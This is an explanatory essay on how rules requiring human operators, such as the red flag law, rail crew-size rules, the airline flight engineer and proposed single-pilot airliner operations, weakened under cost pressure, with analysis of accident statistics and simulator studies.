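# How requirements for human operators and supervisors weakened under cost pressure

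## What it means to require a human, and how such rules weaken

An operator mandate is a binding rule that a human must fill a particular role before an activity may go ahead. Legislatures, regulators and unions have imposed such rules on trains, ships, aircraft, pharmacies and the signing of deeds, either to prevent harm or to hold someone accountable for the result. In an early example from 1865, the British Parliament required a crew of three for every locomotive on a public road, most of which were steam engines doing farm work. One of the three had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag, warn riders, help with horses and signal the driver to stop.

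Parliament weakened the red flag law in stages. In 1878 it dropped the flag for England and let the walker go 20 yards ahead instead of 60. The *Locomotives on Highways Act 1896* then exempted vehicles under three tons, provided they gave off no visible smoke or vapour and drew no more than one other vehicle. These light vehicles needed a bell but no walker, and could travel at up to 14 miles an hour. Heavy engines were not exempt. The *Locomotive Act 1861* had set them a minimum crew (the smallest number of people who may legally operate a vehicle or vessel) of two, and in 1916 Commercial Motor's *The Law of Locomotives* still listed having two people to drive or attend the engine as a legal duty.

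Erosion is a general term for any weakening of an operator mandate, whether by repeal or by less visible means. It does not imply that safety fell, and few people today would want to restore the requirement for a walker.

### Safety and accountability

Rules that require a human have two justifications, which people often confuse. The safety justification is that the human prevents harm. The Federal Railroad Administration, the US rail safety regulator, relied on it when it required two people on most freight trains. According to the Eleventh Circuit's *Florida East Coast Railway LLC versus Federal Railroad Administration* (2026), a federal appeals ruling on that requirement, the agency reasoned that only a second crew member can effectively secure a train with a hand brake, and that one person's fatigue or illness is more dangerous when nobody else is aboard. The accountability justification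 is that a human can be questioned and punished. A notary who witnesses a signature prevents some fraud, but also gives a court a named person to examine under oath.

A machine that did the task equally well would remove the safety justification for requiring a human, but not the accountability justification, because nobody can fine the machine or take away its license. Evidence that removing the human does not increase accidents is therefore a good answer to a safety mandate but nearly irrelevant to an accountability mandate.

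Putting a name on a form can be enough to satisfy a requirement for accountability. Oversight is nominal when it meets the rule on paper but the human lacks the time, information or authority to change the outcome. This risk matters for the newest mandates, the human oversight requirements in AI law, under which a person must be able to review, override or approve an automated system's decisions.

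### Who can change the rule

How easily a mandate weakens depends partly on its legal form, which determines who can change it. Only a legislature can repeal a statute, but an agency rule is easier to change. In the United States, the agency publishes a proposal, takes comments and issues a final rule. Courts then check that the agency stayed within its authority and gave reasonable grounds, without substituting their own view of the policy.

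The Federal Railroad Administration has reversed its position on crew size twice under the same statutory power. It proposed a two-person rule in 2016, withdrew it in 2019, proposed another in 2022 and finalized that one as *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* (2024). Railroads sued, and the Eleventh Circuit upheld the rule in August 2026. Congress could still repeal it. Progressive Railroading reported that one bill, the Train Crew Choice Act, would do so and let freight railroads decide when a train needs two people.

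A certification standard applies to a machine or a worker. The aviation regulator that approves an airliner design also sets the minimum crew, so a manufacturer can eliminate a crew role by designing an aircraft that doesn't need it, as happened with the flight engineer. A professional license reserves a task for the people who hold it. In the US, state legislatures and licensing boards decide how much of that task license holders may delegate.

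A union contract binds only the parties to it, and they can trade a crew clause for pay without asking the public. Some regulators prefer to leave staffing to bargaining. When the FRA dropped its proposed crew size mandate in 2019, it argued that the Railway Labor Act, which governs rail bargaining, had served the industry well on staffing since 1926, according to FreightWaves' *Federal Railroad Administration nixes proposed crew size mandate*. Contracts also come up for renewal. The latest national rail agreements, which cover more than 100,000 employees, run through 2029, according to the Association of American Railroads' *Freight Rail Facts & Statistics*.

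### Six routes of weakening

- Repeal: the body that made the rule withdraws it. In May the Federal Railroad Administration (2026) proposed to rescind its own 2024 rule on certifying rail signal employees.
- Redefinition of the role: a human stays with fewer duties, like the walker without a flag, or the duties pass to a colleague. In driver-only operation a passenger train runs with a driver and no guard or conductor who has safety duties.
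- Exemption or waiver: a named party, or a whole class as in 1896, gets permission not to comply with a rule that stays on the books. Many exemptions rest on an equivalent level of safety, meaning a regulator's finding that an alternative is at least as safe as what the rule prescribes.
- Higher supervision ratio: the regulator raises the largest number of workers or machines that one responsible human may oversee at a time.
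- Remote presence: the human takes part from somewhere else. In remote online notarization, notary and signer meet over live video.
- Non-enforcement: the text stays the same and nobody checks, or the fine is lower than the wage.

Of the ways a rule can weaken, only repeal removes it from the statutes or regulations, so a count of mandates still in force will overstate how many humans are still in place. Even a new mandate may contain exceptions. The 2024 train crew rule does not apply to trains under a remote control operator. It lets small railroads continue established one-person operations after giving notice, and it lets any freight railroad apply to run trains with one person if that would be "as safe or safer".

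### What the required person costs

A rough measure of cost pressure is the hourly cost of the required person divided by the hourly cost of the whole operation, which gives the share of operating cost that would disappear with the role. The share is the same if both costs are measured per mile or per ton. The calculation below is illustrative, and the freight train's running cost and both taxi figures are round assumptions.

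| Operation | Required person | Person, per hour | Whole operation, per hour | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freight train | Conductor | $80 | $3,000 (assumed) | about 3% |
| Airliner | One of two pilots | $698 | $11,515 | about 6% |
| Taxi | Driver | $20 (assumed) | $32 (assumed) | about 63% |

The $80 an hour for the train is based on pay and benefits, because the wage alone understates what an employer pays. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts the mean wage of conductors and yardmasters at $34.72 an hour. The Association of American Railroads puts average pay and benefits at a large railroad at between $135,000 and almost $190,000 a year, or $68 to $95 an hour assuming 2,000 hours of work.

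The airliner figures come from *Aircraft Operating Costs*, a handbook from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, and cover the year to June 2023. Cockpit crew cost passenger carriers $1,396 per block hour, which is measured from gate to gate. Half of that is a rough estimate for one pilot, since captains earn more than copilots and long flights carry extra crew. The $11,515 covers everything a large passenger airline spends money on, including reservations and advertising. One pilot accounts for 12% of the cost of operating the aircraft alone, which is $5,799. Airlines for America's *U.S. Passenger Carrier Delay Costs* (2025) gives a much higher share for crew, 35% of direct operating cost in 2024, but that includes every pilot and flight attendant on board.

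Other assumptions would change the shares but not their order. If the train cost only $1,500 an hour to run, the conductor's pay would still be about 5% of that. If the taxi's other costs equalled the driver's pay, the driver's pay would be half the total.

Companies can fight hard over a small share of their costs. Six railroads and two trade associations went to court over the requirement for a second crew member, and one group of them complained that the FRA had ignored "substantial" labor costs. Profit margins help to explain why. If an airline spends $95 to earn $100, cutting its costs by 6% saves $5.70 and more than doubles its profit, until competitors make the same cut and fares fall. An airline that keeps its second pilot would then struggle, because its fares would have fallen but its costs would not.

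A machine's owner may also lose more from the limits a required human puts on the machine than from the wage. Nobody can walk ahead of a car doing 14 miles an hour, so early motorists lost most of their cars' speed as well as paying the walker for the day. The same applies to any role that limits how fast, how long or where a machine can run.

### Rasmussen's model of drift

The Danish safety researcher Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, described how pressure to cut costs and effort moves everyday work toward unsafe practice. He pictured working practice as a point moving within three boundaries: economic failure, unacceptable workload, and unsafe work. Managers push practice away from economic failure by asking for savings, and workers push it away from overload by finding easier ways to do the job. Both pushes lead toward the safety boundary, while small local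 improvisations, which Rasmussen compared to Brownian motion, keep shifting the point's position. Safety campaigns push practice back from the safety boundary, but only for as long as someone keeps them up.

People working in a hazardous system also have trouble seeing the safety boundary. These systems usually have several layers of defence, and when one lapses nothing visible happens, because the others hold. Rasmussen argued that the layers therefore tend to decay together under steady cost pressure. His main illustration was the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge. The people in charge of vessel design, cargo, passenger numbers and schedules had each economized within their own department, and none of them could see the combined loss of safety margin.

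A second crew member is a layer of this kind. A railroad or airline that removes one will probably see nothing change for years, whether or not the decision was wise. Rasmussen also observed that real work never follows the rulebook to the letter, so after an accident it is easy to find someone to blame who broke a formal rule by following normal practice. With fewer people in the system, that person is more likely to be the only remaining operator.

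It is unclear how far to trust the model, because Rasmussen drew on court reports from disasters, including Bhopal and Chernobyl, and such reports leave out firms that cut costs and stayed safe. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* later reproduced the drift in a simulation, which shows that the mechanism is coherent but not how often real firms drift. Rasmussen also did not think that every layer deserves protection. He thought that excessive margins tend to deteriorate under pressure anyway, and that working close to a boundary people can see may be safer than relying on them.

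### Three rival explanations

A mandate may weaken because a machine has taken over the required person's tasks, making the role unnecessary. It may also weaken because cost outweighed safety, leaving fewer people to do the same tasks. Or the cause may be political, such as a change of government, a weakened union or a well-organized lobby.

These explanations predict different things. If the role had become unnecessary, the technology should arrive before the role is removed, and accidents should not rise afterwards. If cost was the reason, the removal should follow competition and financial losses, and the remaining staff should end up doing the absent person's work. If politics was the reason, the decision should reverse while technology and costs stay roughly the same. More than one explanation can fit the same case. The cars that Parliament exempted in 1896 were lighter and cleaner than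 traction engines, a crew of three would have made private motoring very expensive, and people who hoped to sell cars had lobbied for the change.

Accident statistics often cannot settle whether a required human makes operations safer, because serious accidents are rare and their causes tangled. The outcome then largely depends on whether defenders of the requirement must show that the human adds safety, or challengers must show that removing the human does not reduce it. In 2019 the FRA declined to regulate train crew size because its data did not establish that one-person trains were less safe. In 2024 it regulated crew size without conclusive numbers, citing longer trains, a rise in accidents from human error, and research on what crews do. The Eleventh Circuit held that an agency need not wait for ideal data. Some of the evidence had changed in those five years, but the burden of proof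 had also shifted from the requirement's defenders to its challengers.

Party seems to explain only part of that reversal. The first Trump administration withdrew the crew proposal, and the Biden administration issued the rule. The National Taxpayers Union's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds “Full Crew” Railroad Regulation, 2-1* points out that the appeals judges split two to one by the party of the president who had appointed them. But the second Trump administration defended the rule in court, and the Brotherhood of Locomotive Engineers and Trainmen, a rail union, gave it full credit for the win. A political explanation has to account for both that defense and the same administration's proposal, three months earlier, to scrap the certification rule for signal employees.

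The nine cases that follow are not a random sample. Six come from transport, and most are well documented because people fought over them. They include no mandates that went unchallenged or lapsed without a dispute, so the share of the nine that survived cannot be used to estimate how often such rules survive.

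## The flight engineer, 1948 to 1981

A flight engineer was the third member of an airliner's cockpit crew and looked after the engines, fuel and other systems while two pilots flew. The first flight engineers were mechanics. Pan American began carrying them in 1933 because it flew to parts of Latin America with few repair shops. Domestic airlines mostly did without them until after the Second World War, when four-engine airliners brought many more controls into the cockpit. Pilots at the time counted 188 items needing their attention in the DC-3, 343 in the DC-4 and 445 in the DC-6, according to the FAA's historian, Nick Komons, in the staff magazine FAA World (1981). All three aircraft flew domestic routes with a crew of two.

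### The 80,000-pound rule

After a series of fatal crashes in the first half of 1947, President Truman appointed a board of inquiry under James Landis. On its recommendation, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then wrote the safety rules, held hearings on crew size. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the main pilots' union, wanted a third crew member because of heavier traffic, complex aircraft, constant radio work and fatigue. The airlines replied that the engineer's former duties, such as repairs at remote stations, were no longer necessary on domestic routes. Eastern and TWA were the only airlines that favored a third crew member, according to the chronology in McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf (1981), *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement*. Both had already committed to the Lockheed Constellation, which had a built-in engineer's station.

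In April 1948 the Board required a flight engineer on airliners with a maximum takeoff weight above 80,000 pounds. Komons called the rule arbitrary because weight does not determine how hard a crew works and the lack of an engineer had caused none of the crashes. The threshold also exempted the 73,000-pound DC-4, the type involved in most of the crashes, probably because the Board wanted to limit the cost to airlines.

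American Airlines asked the Board to exempt its DC-6s, which had no engineer's station. The engineer would have to ride in the jump seat, out of reach of every dial and switch. The Board refused, reasoning that he would still be an extra observer. The rule's stated purpose was to relieve the pilots of mechanical work, which an engineer in the jump seat could not do, so the oversight was nominal almost from the first day.

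The Board also declined to specify whether the engineer should be a pilot or a mechanic, and two unions fought over the job for more than a decade. When jets arrived in the late 1950s, ALPA insisted that the engineer be a pilot. American had already promised the job to its mechanics, so the airline avoided a strike by adding a fourth crewman with no duties, who was nicknamed the "featherbird". Removing him took nearly six years of labor trouble and a presidential commission. By then, according to FAA World, ALPA controlled the third seat at all but four US airlines. ALPA argued that the engineer made flying safer, but it now also had an interest in protecting his job.

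### From weight to workload

In 1965 the FAA replaced the weight threshold with a workload test for aircraft certified after January 1, 1964. Under section 25.1523 of the federal aviation regulations, a manufacturer must set a minimum crew sufficient for safe operation. It must consider each crew member's workload, how easily each can reach and use the necessary controls, and the kinds of flying the aircraft will do. Appendix D to part 25 lists what the FAA considers, including basic functions such as navigation and collision avoidance, and the number, urgency and complexity of operating procedures.

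The workload test had a much better rationale than the weight threshold, but it made the requirement for a third crew member harder to defend. An airliner's weight was easy to check, and better instruments did not bring it below 80,000 pounds. Manufacturers could reduce workload through design, however, and every improvement in automation was a new argument for a smaller crew. ALPA had sought a weight threshold as early as 1939, when, according to its *History of Pride*, it called for three pilots on every aircraft over 25,000 pounds.

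The manufacturer also chose which crew size to propose. The FAA believed it could only accept or reject that proposal, and that it had to certify any aircraft that met the standard. It did not claim the power to make the manufacturer test a three-person version for comparison. ALPA disagreed, pointing out that the statute allows any tests the agency reasonably considers necessary for safety.

There was no agreed way to measure workload. Manufacturers relied on time-line analysis, which adds up the observable tasks in each phase of flight and compares the result with an earlier aircraft. Douglas, which built the DC-9, conceded that this method left out mental work. As late as 1981, the FAA had not written the chapter on minimum crews in its flight test guide.

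Two-person cockpits that had already been approved became the basis for judging new ones. The FAA approved the first DC-9 for a two-person crew in 1965, and later versions were compared with earlier ones. Boeing chose its two-person 737 as the standard for the 757 and 767. A manufacturer therefore had to show that a new cockpit took no more work to operate than the last two-person cockpit, which is easier than showing that two people are as safe as three.

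### The 737 disputes

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 for a two-person crew in 1967. ALPA's *Aviation's Safeguard* says that Boeing required three on the first 737s, but the Task Force's chronology records a two-person certification. Labor arbitration kept a third crew member on board at several airlines.

After a long evaluation at United, federal arbitrators found that two people should eventually be enough, but that a third would add to safety while the aircraft was new. In 1970 a panel ordered three-person crews at United for the length of the next union contract, and Western, Wien and Frontier accepted the same. In 1971 an arbitrator let Aloha fly the same aircraft with two because its routes in Hawaii had fair weather and light traffic. Two years later another arbitrator ruled for three at Wien Air Alaska because its conditions were more like United's, although the federal minimum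 was two everywhere.

Contract protection for the third seat did not last. Frontier's pilots gave it up in 1976. Wien cut its crews to two the following year, and its pilots went on strike on May 7 (Kraus, 2023, *Tensions, Trials, and Tribulations*). The strike ended in 1979, when an emergency board appointed by President Carter got both sides to accept two-person crews. Congress had ordered the board in Public Law 95-504 (catalogue entry in The Online Books Page, *More about Air Line Pilots Association*), the act that deregulated the airlines. Only United and Western still flew the 737 with three-person crews.

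By 1979 the arbitrators' reason for a third person, that the 737 was new, no longer applied. Airlines also had a stronger motive to save money. Boeing's *767-300 Flight Deck Controls*, a note on the company's cockpit designs, gives two reasons for extending the two-person cockpit to the 757 and 767: heavy price competition after deregulation, and more reliable systems together with the 737's good record.

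### The DC-9-80 and the threatened walkout

In August 1977 Douglas applied to certify a new version of the DC-9, the DC-9-80, for a crew of two. The main cockpit change was a digital system that combined the autopilot, automatic throttle and flight guidance. The test program took more than 1,000 flight hours, and FAA staff took part in 40 percent of them. It included a "mini-airline", in which Douglas and FAA pilots flew realistic schedules through busy airspace for three days at a stretch, with simulated equipment failures and pilot incapacitation.

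The evaluation team agreed unanimously that two people could fly the aircraft safely, and the FAA certified it in August 1980. ALPA read the same daily logs and pointed out the many pilot errors in them. The union asked how many errors crews would make when workload was high if they made these when it was low.

That December ALPA began a publicity campaign called Operation USA. It then threatened a one-day national stoppage in March unless the president appointed independent experts to study crew size, according to Kraus. The administration agreed, and the deal averted a walkout on March 2, as The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)* reported. In his memorandum of March 5, President Reagan gave a more neutral reason for the study, that the FAA then had no administrator to settle the question.

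Reagan gave the panel 120 days. Its chairman, John McLucas, had run the FAA from 1975 to 1977, so he was not entirely an outsider. The other members were Fred Drinkwater, who headed aircraft operations at a NASA research center, and Howard Leaf, an Air Force general and former test pilot. They borrowed specialists from NASA and the Air Force, held ten days of public hearings and rode in the cockpit on dozens of flights.

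### The pilots' case and the manufacturers' case

ALPA and the flight engineers' union argued that a third person gave an extra margin when several things went wrong at once, though they did not generally claim that two-person aircraft were unsafe. They said two pilots could reach the limit of what they could handle in unpredictable but common situations, such as a late change of approach, a cabin disturbance or a failed instrument. A third person could share the work, catch errors, help watch for traffic, and take over tasks if a pilot fell ill. The unions also distrusted the automation that was supposed to replace the flight engineer. Airlines could legally dispatch an aircraft with some equipment out of order, and that equipment might include the systems that had justified the smaller crew.

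The manufacturers and airlines answered that automation had removed most of the engineer's work, and that a person with little to do gets bored and distracts the others. They argued that two people coordinate more easily than three, and that an engineer has a poor view out of the cockpit, particularly from a side-facing panel. If the engineer fell ill, a pilot might have to leave his seat to work the engineer's controls, whereas in a two-person cockpit either pilot could reach everything. They also said that if airlines were burdening crews with cabin problems and company radio calls, they should stop.

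Both sides' arguments had weaknesses. ALPA wanted a third crew member because of dangerous air traffic, but asked for one only on the new jets, not on the existing two-person aircraft that would fly in the same traffic. The manufacturers relied on a workload method that could not measure stress or thinking. The panel also found that pilots used to three-person crews tended to doubt that two were as safe, while pilots used to two saw no difference. Both sides had considerable self-interest, but McLucas and colleagues refused to attribute either position to that alone, which seems fair.

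### What the accident record showed

The two sides had brought contradictory studies. Boeing claimed that two-person jets were safer. ALPA got the opposite result, partly by adding turboprops, which had a worse record, to the two-person group. The FAA's study found a significantly lower accident rate for two-person aircraft. When the Task Force applied the FAA's criteria for excluding irrelevant accidents, it excluded 50 that the agency had kept, and the difference disappeared.

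The Task Force then started again from raw data on scheduled US passenger jets, which had 230 accidents from 1971 to 1980. An accident was any event that killed or seriously injured someone or substantially damaged the aircraft. The Task Force classed 74 of the accidents as crew-related because federal investigators had named a pilot or flight engineer as a cause or factor.

| Accident rate, 1971–1980 | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
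|---|---|---|
| All accidents, per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related, per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All accidents, per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related, per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

The large apparent advantage for two-person crews in the first row is the only difference that McLucas and colleagues found statistically significant, but most of it came from the Boeing 747, whose accidents were mainly injuries from turbulence. A 747 spends hours in cruise with several hundred people aboard, some of them out of their seats, so there are many chances for an injury that has nothing to do with the size of the cockpit crew.

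The rates of crew-related accidents are a better test, but they are based on few accidents. The published rates imply about 23 crew-related accidents on two-person aircraft and 51 on three-person aircraft. Two-person aircraft made about 35 percent of the departures, so if crew size made no difference, they should have had about 26 of the 74 accidents. The difference between 23 and 26 could easily be due to chance.

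Counting by flight hours reverses the result. Two-person aircraft flew shorter trips, averaging about 55 minutes compared with 110 for the others, so they accounted for only about 21 percent of the hours. In proportion to those hours, they would have had about 16 crew-related accidents, but they had 23. A standard chi-square test on these reconstructed counts gives about a 4 percent probability of a gap this large by chance alone, or 6 percent with the usual correction for small numbers, so the result is on the edge of the conventional 5 percent threshold. The Task Force preferred to count by departures because most accidents happen near airports, and it was probably right. Still, the headline rates make the record look more one-sided than it was.

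Even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret because, except for the 737, crew size depended on aircraft type. Comparing crews therefore also meant comparing different aircraft on different routes. The panel's staff searched the full investigation files for the 74 accidents to learn whether another crew member would have helped, but investigators had not considered crew size in any of them, even indirectly.

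### Evidence for the third crew member

The best evidence for the pilots came from NASA's confidential reporting system, in which pilots and controllers described their own mistakes and near misses. The Task Force examined 282 reports of aircraft straying from their assigned altitude between May 1978 and June 1980. Two-person crews appeared to have a significantly higher rate of such reports, and they reported more trouble with distractions.

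The panel looked separately at near misses in which three-person crews reported noticing the other aircraft in time to take evasive action. The third crew member saw it first in 37 percent of these cases, slightly more than an equal share, even though he had the worst view. Without him, however, one of the pilots might have seen it a moment later.

McLucas and colleagues gave these findings little weight because the reports were voluntary and unverified, and did not record crew size. The staff had to infer crew size from the narratives, and could do so for only 86 of the 149 altitude reports on two-engine aircraft. The panel also argued that if two-person crews made more errors, they should also have had more accidents and violations.

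That last argument is weaker than the others. An altitude error seldom leads to a collision, because a controller or another crew usually catches it. As in Rasmussen's model, a loss of safety margin might therefore not appear in ten years of accident data.

Other evidence weakened the case for a third crew member. Federal investigators had studied 17 approach and landing accidents, 12 of them involving three-person crews. The third person had warned the pilot that the aircraft was off its proper path in only two of those 12. There was also little support for keeping a third person as a backup for a sick pilot. The panel found 84 cases of a crew member becoming incapacitated in flight on US airlines since 1962, and none had led to a fatal accident.

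### The verdict

On July 2, 1981, the Task Force concluded unanimously that the DC-9-80 was safe with a two-person flight crew and that the FAA had certified it properly. It judged that the 757, the 767 and the European A310 could also be safe with two, subject to certification, and that safety did not justify adding a third person to any of them.

The panel found the two safety records "statistically indistinguishable" and inferred that two-person aircraft were "at least as safe". The statistics do not quite support this, because failing to find a difference is weaker than showing that none exists, particularly with so few accidents. The inference makes sense only if defenders of the third seat carry the burden of proof. In 1948 the Board had put that burden on the airlines, and it kept the engineer even where he had nothing to do.

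By 1981, however, there was a strong argument that the flight engineer had become unnecessary. Jets with two-person cockpit crews had flown in US service since the mid-1960s and had made more than 19 million departures. In 1980 they accounted for 42 percent of scheduled passenger departures, and the major US airlines had no fatal passenger accident that year. The technology that made two-person crews possible also came well before most flight engineer positions were removed.

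ALPA did not get the third crew member it wanted, but it did get some of what it wanted on procedure. The panel recommended that the FAA add working airline pilots to its certification teams, test combinations of failed equipment when setting crew size, and hire more software experts. It also urged manufacturers to use simulators more. According to FAA World, the union's leaders had agreed to abide by the panel's verdict.

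### The 757, the 767 and the last engineers

Boeing had been preparing for either outcome. Its *767-300 Flight Deck* explains that the company thought the 757 and 767 would need at least an optional two-person cockpit to sell over the long term, because it would save weight and operating costs. By the end of 1978 Boeing was planning three cockpit layouts for the 767. Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner* recounts that Eastern, the first customer for the 757, agreed under union pressure to keep a third person in the cockpit. In August 1981, a month after the verdict, *757/767 Flight Crew Interface* (Hancock, 1981) still described both aircraft in two-person and three-person versions.

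The two-person version quickly became standard. Boeing had already started building 767s with an engineer's station and had to convert about 30 of them, according to Hamilton (2026) in *The 767*. Only Ansett, an Australian airline, took delivery of a 767 with the third seat.

Hamilton describes labor savings of millions of dollars a year, which is plausible for a fleet but probably not for a single aircraft. Suppose a 767 flew 3,500 hours a year and each engineer flew 700. The airline would need five engineers per aircraft, so it would save $1 million a year only if each one cost $200,000, well above what engineers cost in the early 1980s. Airlines also saved money because the 757 and 767 shared a cockpit design, so they could train pilots once and schedule them on both.

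Cost explains the timing of the third crew member's removal better than technology does. The FAA had required only two crew members on the 737 since 1967, but United kept a third until 1981. The main changes in the late 1970s were that competition between airlines grew and unions became less able to resist it.

The verdict left existing flight engineers in their cockpits. The 1965 change had kept the 80,000-pound rule in force for older designs, and later aircraft with an engineer's station, such as the DC-10 and the first 747s, were certified for a crew of three. Airlines generally kept engineers on these aircraft until the aircraft retired. Most engineers at US airlines were by then junior pilots, and many could move up to the copilot's seat, so losing the role was easier for them to accept than it would have been for mechanics.

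The workload test could not reduce the crew below two, because a separate operating rule, section 121.385, provided that on large airliners "the minimum pilot crew is two pilots". Anyone proposing to fly an airliner with one pilot would have to change that rule as well.

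## Proposals to fly airliners with one pilot

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed two ways to fly large airliners with one pilot at the controls. In extended minimum crew operations (eMCO), both pilots handle takeoff and landing, but in cruise one flies alone while the other rests. In single-pilot operations, one pilot flies the whole trip. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, said it might allow single-pilot operations at a later stage.

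Airline pilots already spend short periods alone at the controls, for example when the other pilot goes to the toilet. European guidance also lets one pilot nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to wake up properly. Under extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), a pilot would be alone for up to about two and a half hours, and the other might sleep outside the cockpit. The pilot flying would have to call the other back for a serious failure or a difficult decision.

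### The saving, and who wanted it

Long flights carry three or four pilots because the law limits how long each may work. AVweb's *Proposal Launched For Single-Pilot Airline Ops During Cruise Flight Phase* explains that eMCO would let airlines use only two pilots on some of these flights. Dropping one pilot from a 12-hour flight would save about $8,400, based on the rough figure of $698 per pilot per hour used earlier.

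Between 2019 and 2022, Airbus and the business jet maker Dassault applied to EASA for approval of eMCO, according to Travel Tomorrow. Airbus argued that pilots could organize their time in the cockpit better during cruise. The company may have wanted to go further. According to ALPA, its chief executive suggested in 2021 that the A350 freighter could be a "candidate" for single-pilot operations.

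In their *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (2025), Rutten, Zon and Roelen expected eMCO to bring little economic benefit unless regulators also relaxed the limits on flying hours, and they found no sign of plans to do so. If the limits stayed the same, an airline would pay for new automation, procedures and training and still need the same number of pilots.

### The European study

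EASA commissioned the research behind that report from a consortium led by NLR, the Dutch aerospace center. The researchers listed the situations a two-pilot crew must handle, from routine radio calls to fires, and considered how one pilot would handle each while the other rested. They drew on earlier studies, interviews with industry, a large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments.

EASA's *Introduction of extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO)*, the terms of reference for the new rules, had required eMCO to be at least as safe as today's two-pilot flying. Manufacturers told the researchers that eMCO aircraft would have new systems to support and monitor the lone pilot but did not supply the details, so the study could not judge how well those systems would work.

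### Losing the second opinion

*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes an experiment in which nine crews flew through two emergencies in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich in September 2024. In each, the captain left the cockpit and the copilot flew alone until he decided to call the captain back. The first emergency was a sick passenger who seemed to recover and then had a heart attack. In the second, one hydraulic system overheated and another failed just as the captain returned to his seat.

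The copilots did not find flying alone especially demanding during the medical emergency. Their median rating for mental demand was 3 out of 10 while they were alone and 4 once the captain was back on duty. For the hydraulic failures, the corresponding ratings were 7.9 and 6.8, and two copilots gave their time alone the maximum of 10.

The copilots also made mistakes that a colleague might have caught. One decided to divert to Lisbon without noticing that the airport had closed because of crosswinds, and realized this only when he explained his plan to the captain. Another accidentally switched off the autopilot seconds after the first hydraulic failure, and noticed because doing so set off a second warning.

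In eight of the 18 runs, the copilot chose a diversion airport before the captain was back on duty, and in four of those the crew later changed it. Two of these four crews switched to London, about an hour farther away, after leaving reverse thrust out of their landing calculations. The researchers doubted whether flying an extra hour with two failed hydraulic systems was safer than landing sooner.

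Copilots found it difficult to decide when to call the captain back. In the medical emergency, five of the nine waited until a doctor on board asked for an immediate landing. Those who called earlier tended to have less work to do alone. Many pilots said that on a real flight they would feel pressure not to wake a captain without good reason. They feared this pressure would grow if airlines used eMCO to extend flights, because interrupting the captain's rest could mean that the crew could no longer legally reach the destination. Relaxing the limits on flying hours would make eMCO profitable, but it would also discourage a lone pilot from asking for help.

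### Fatigue and waking up

Rutten, Fischer and colleagues describe the second experiment, which used an Airbus A320 simulator, in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia” and Task 6* (2025). Five crews arrived at three in the morning after about three and a half hours of sleep. Each captain then flew alone while the first officer slept in the cockpit seat, wearing electrodes that recorded his sleep.

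Four of the five captains reported high fatigue while alone, and several thought they had briefly fallen asleep. It is hard to know how much of their fatigue came from being alone, because they could not have coffee or food as they normally would, and there were no ordinary two-pilot flights for comparison.

The sleeping pilot has a different problem, sleep inertia, which is grogginess after waking that can last up to 35 minutes. In three of the runs, an engine caught fire a few minutes after the first officer woke. These crews discharged the first fire extinguisher after an average of 1.2 minutes, compared with 1.0 minutes for the two crews whose first officer had been awake for about an hour. But one of the three woken pilots did not consider himself fit to act, so the captain did both jobs. The similar times are only mildly reassuring, because the sample was tiny, the pilots woke from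 light sleep, and grogginess generally affects accuracy more than speed.

A rule that keeps a newly woken pilot from acting too soon may not work in an emergency. In the A350 experiment, returning captains were supposed to wait 15 minutes before acting or joining in decisions, but they broke the rule in 11 of the 18 runs. None of them had been asleep, which probably made waiting harder, but several pilots said a fixed delay was unrealistic anyway.

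Some emergencies, such as a sudden loss of cabin pressure, leave no time to wait. At 35,000 feet, people typically have 15 to 30 seconds before they can no longer act usefully. In that time, a resting pilot would have to wake up, understand what was happening and put on an oxygen mask. Toilet breaks are also a problem, because healthy pilots go a little more than two hours between them on average, while the experiments assumed rest periods of two and a half hours.

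### Incapacitation

A second pilot can notice when the first is no longer fit to fly. In a 1971 simulation cited by Rutten, Zon and Roelen, pilots took 90 seconds on average to detect a colleague's subtle incapacitation. The researchers found no instrument that could recognize as many kinds of incapacitation as a person can. Cabin crew could check on a lone pilot every 15 minutes or so, but they might come too late, and cargo flights often have no cabin crew.

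Pilots in the survey reported noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice in every 1,000 flight hours. That rate is surprisingly high, but the survey did not define "subtle incapacitation", and some pilots probably counted ordinary tiredness.

*Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) cites US accident data from the 1980s on 32 pilot incapacitations in charter and other on-demand flying, which led to 32 deaths, all on single-pilot flights. Scheduled airlines had 51 incapacitations in the same period, and each time the other pilot recovered the aircraft safely. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because a lone pilot who recovered and landed might never have appeared in accident data. Some small aircraft can now land themselves if the pilot collapses.

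### The finding and the delay to 2030

In June 2025 the researchers concluded that nobody could currently demonstrate an equivalent level of safety for extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO). The main unsolved problems were detecting incapacitation, replacing the cross-check and dealing with sleep inertia. They found that single-pilot flight raised the same kinds of problem, which were also unsolved and were harder to solve.

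The simulator experiments, with nine crews in one and five in the other, could reveal hazards but not measure how often they would cause an accident, so they did not establish that eMCO is less safe. The 1981 Task Force also had inconclusive evidence, but it approved the smaller crew. EASA reached a different outcome partly because it had put the burden of proof on those who wanted to change the rule.

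EASA published its terms of reference in late 2023 and expected to decide in 2027. In January 2025 it postponed the decision to 2030 (Goytia, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*, 2025). The final report did not come out for another five months, but both simulator experiments had already finished, so EASA may have known roughly what they showed.

AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* reports that EASA has since made eMCO part of its "smart cockpit" work instead of writing separate rules for it. The smart cockpit would reduce pilots' workload and monitor their alertness, and manufacturers would first have to prove its benefits on normal two-pilot flights. In *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe*, Dubois thought Airbus automation projects such as Dragonfly might now stay at the research stage for years.

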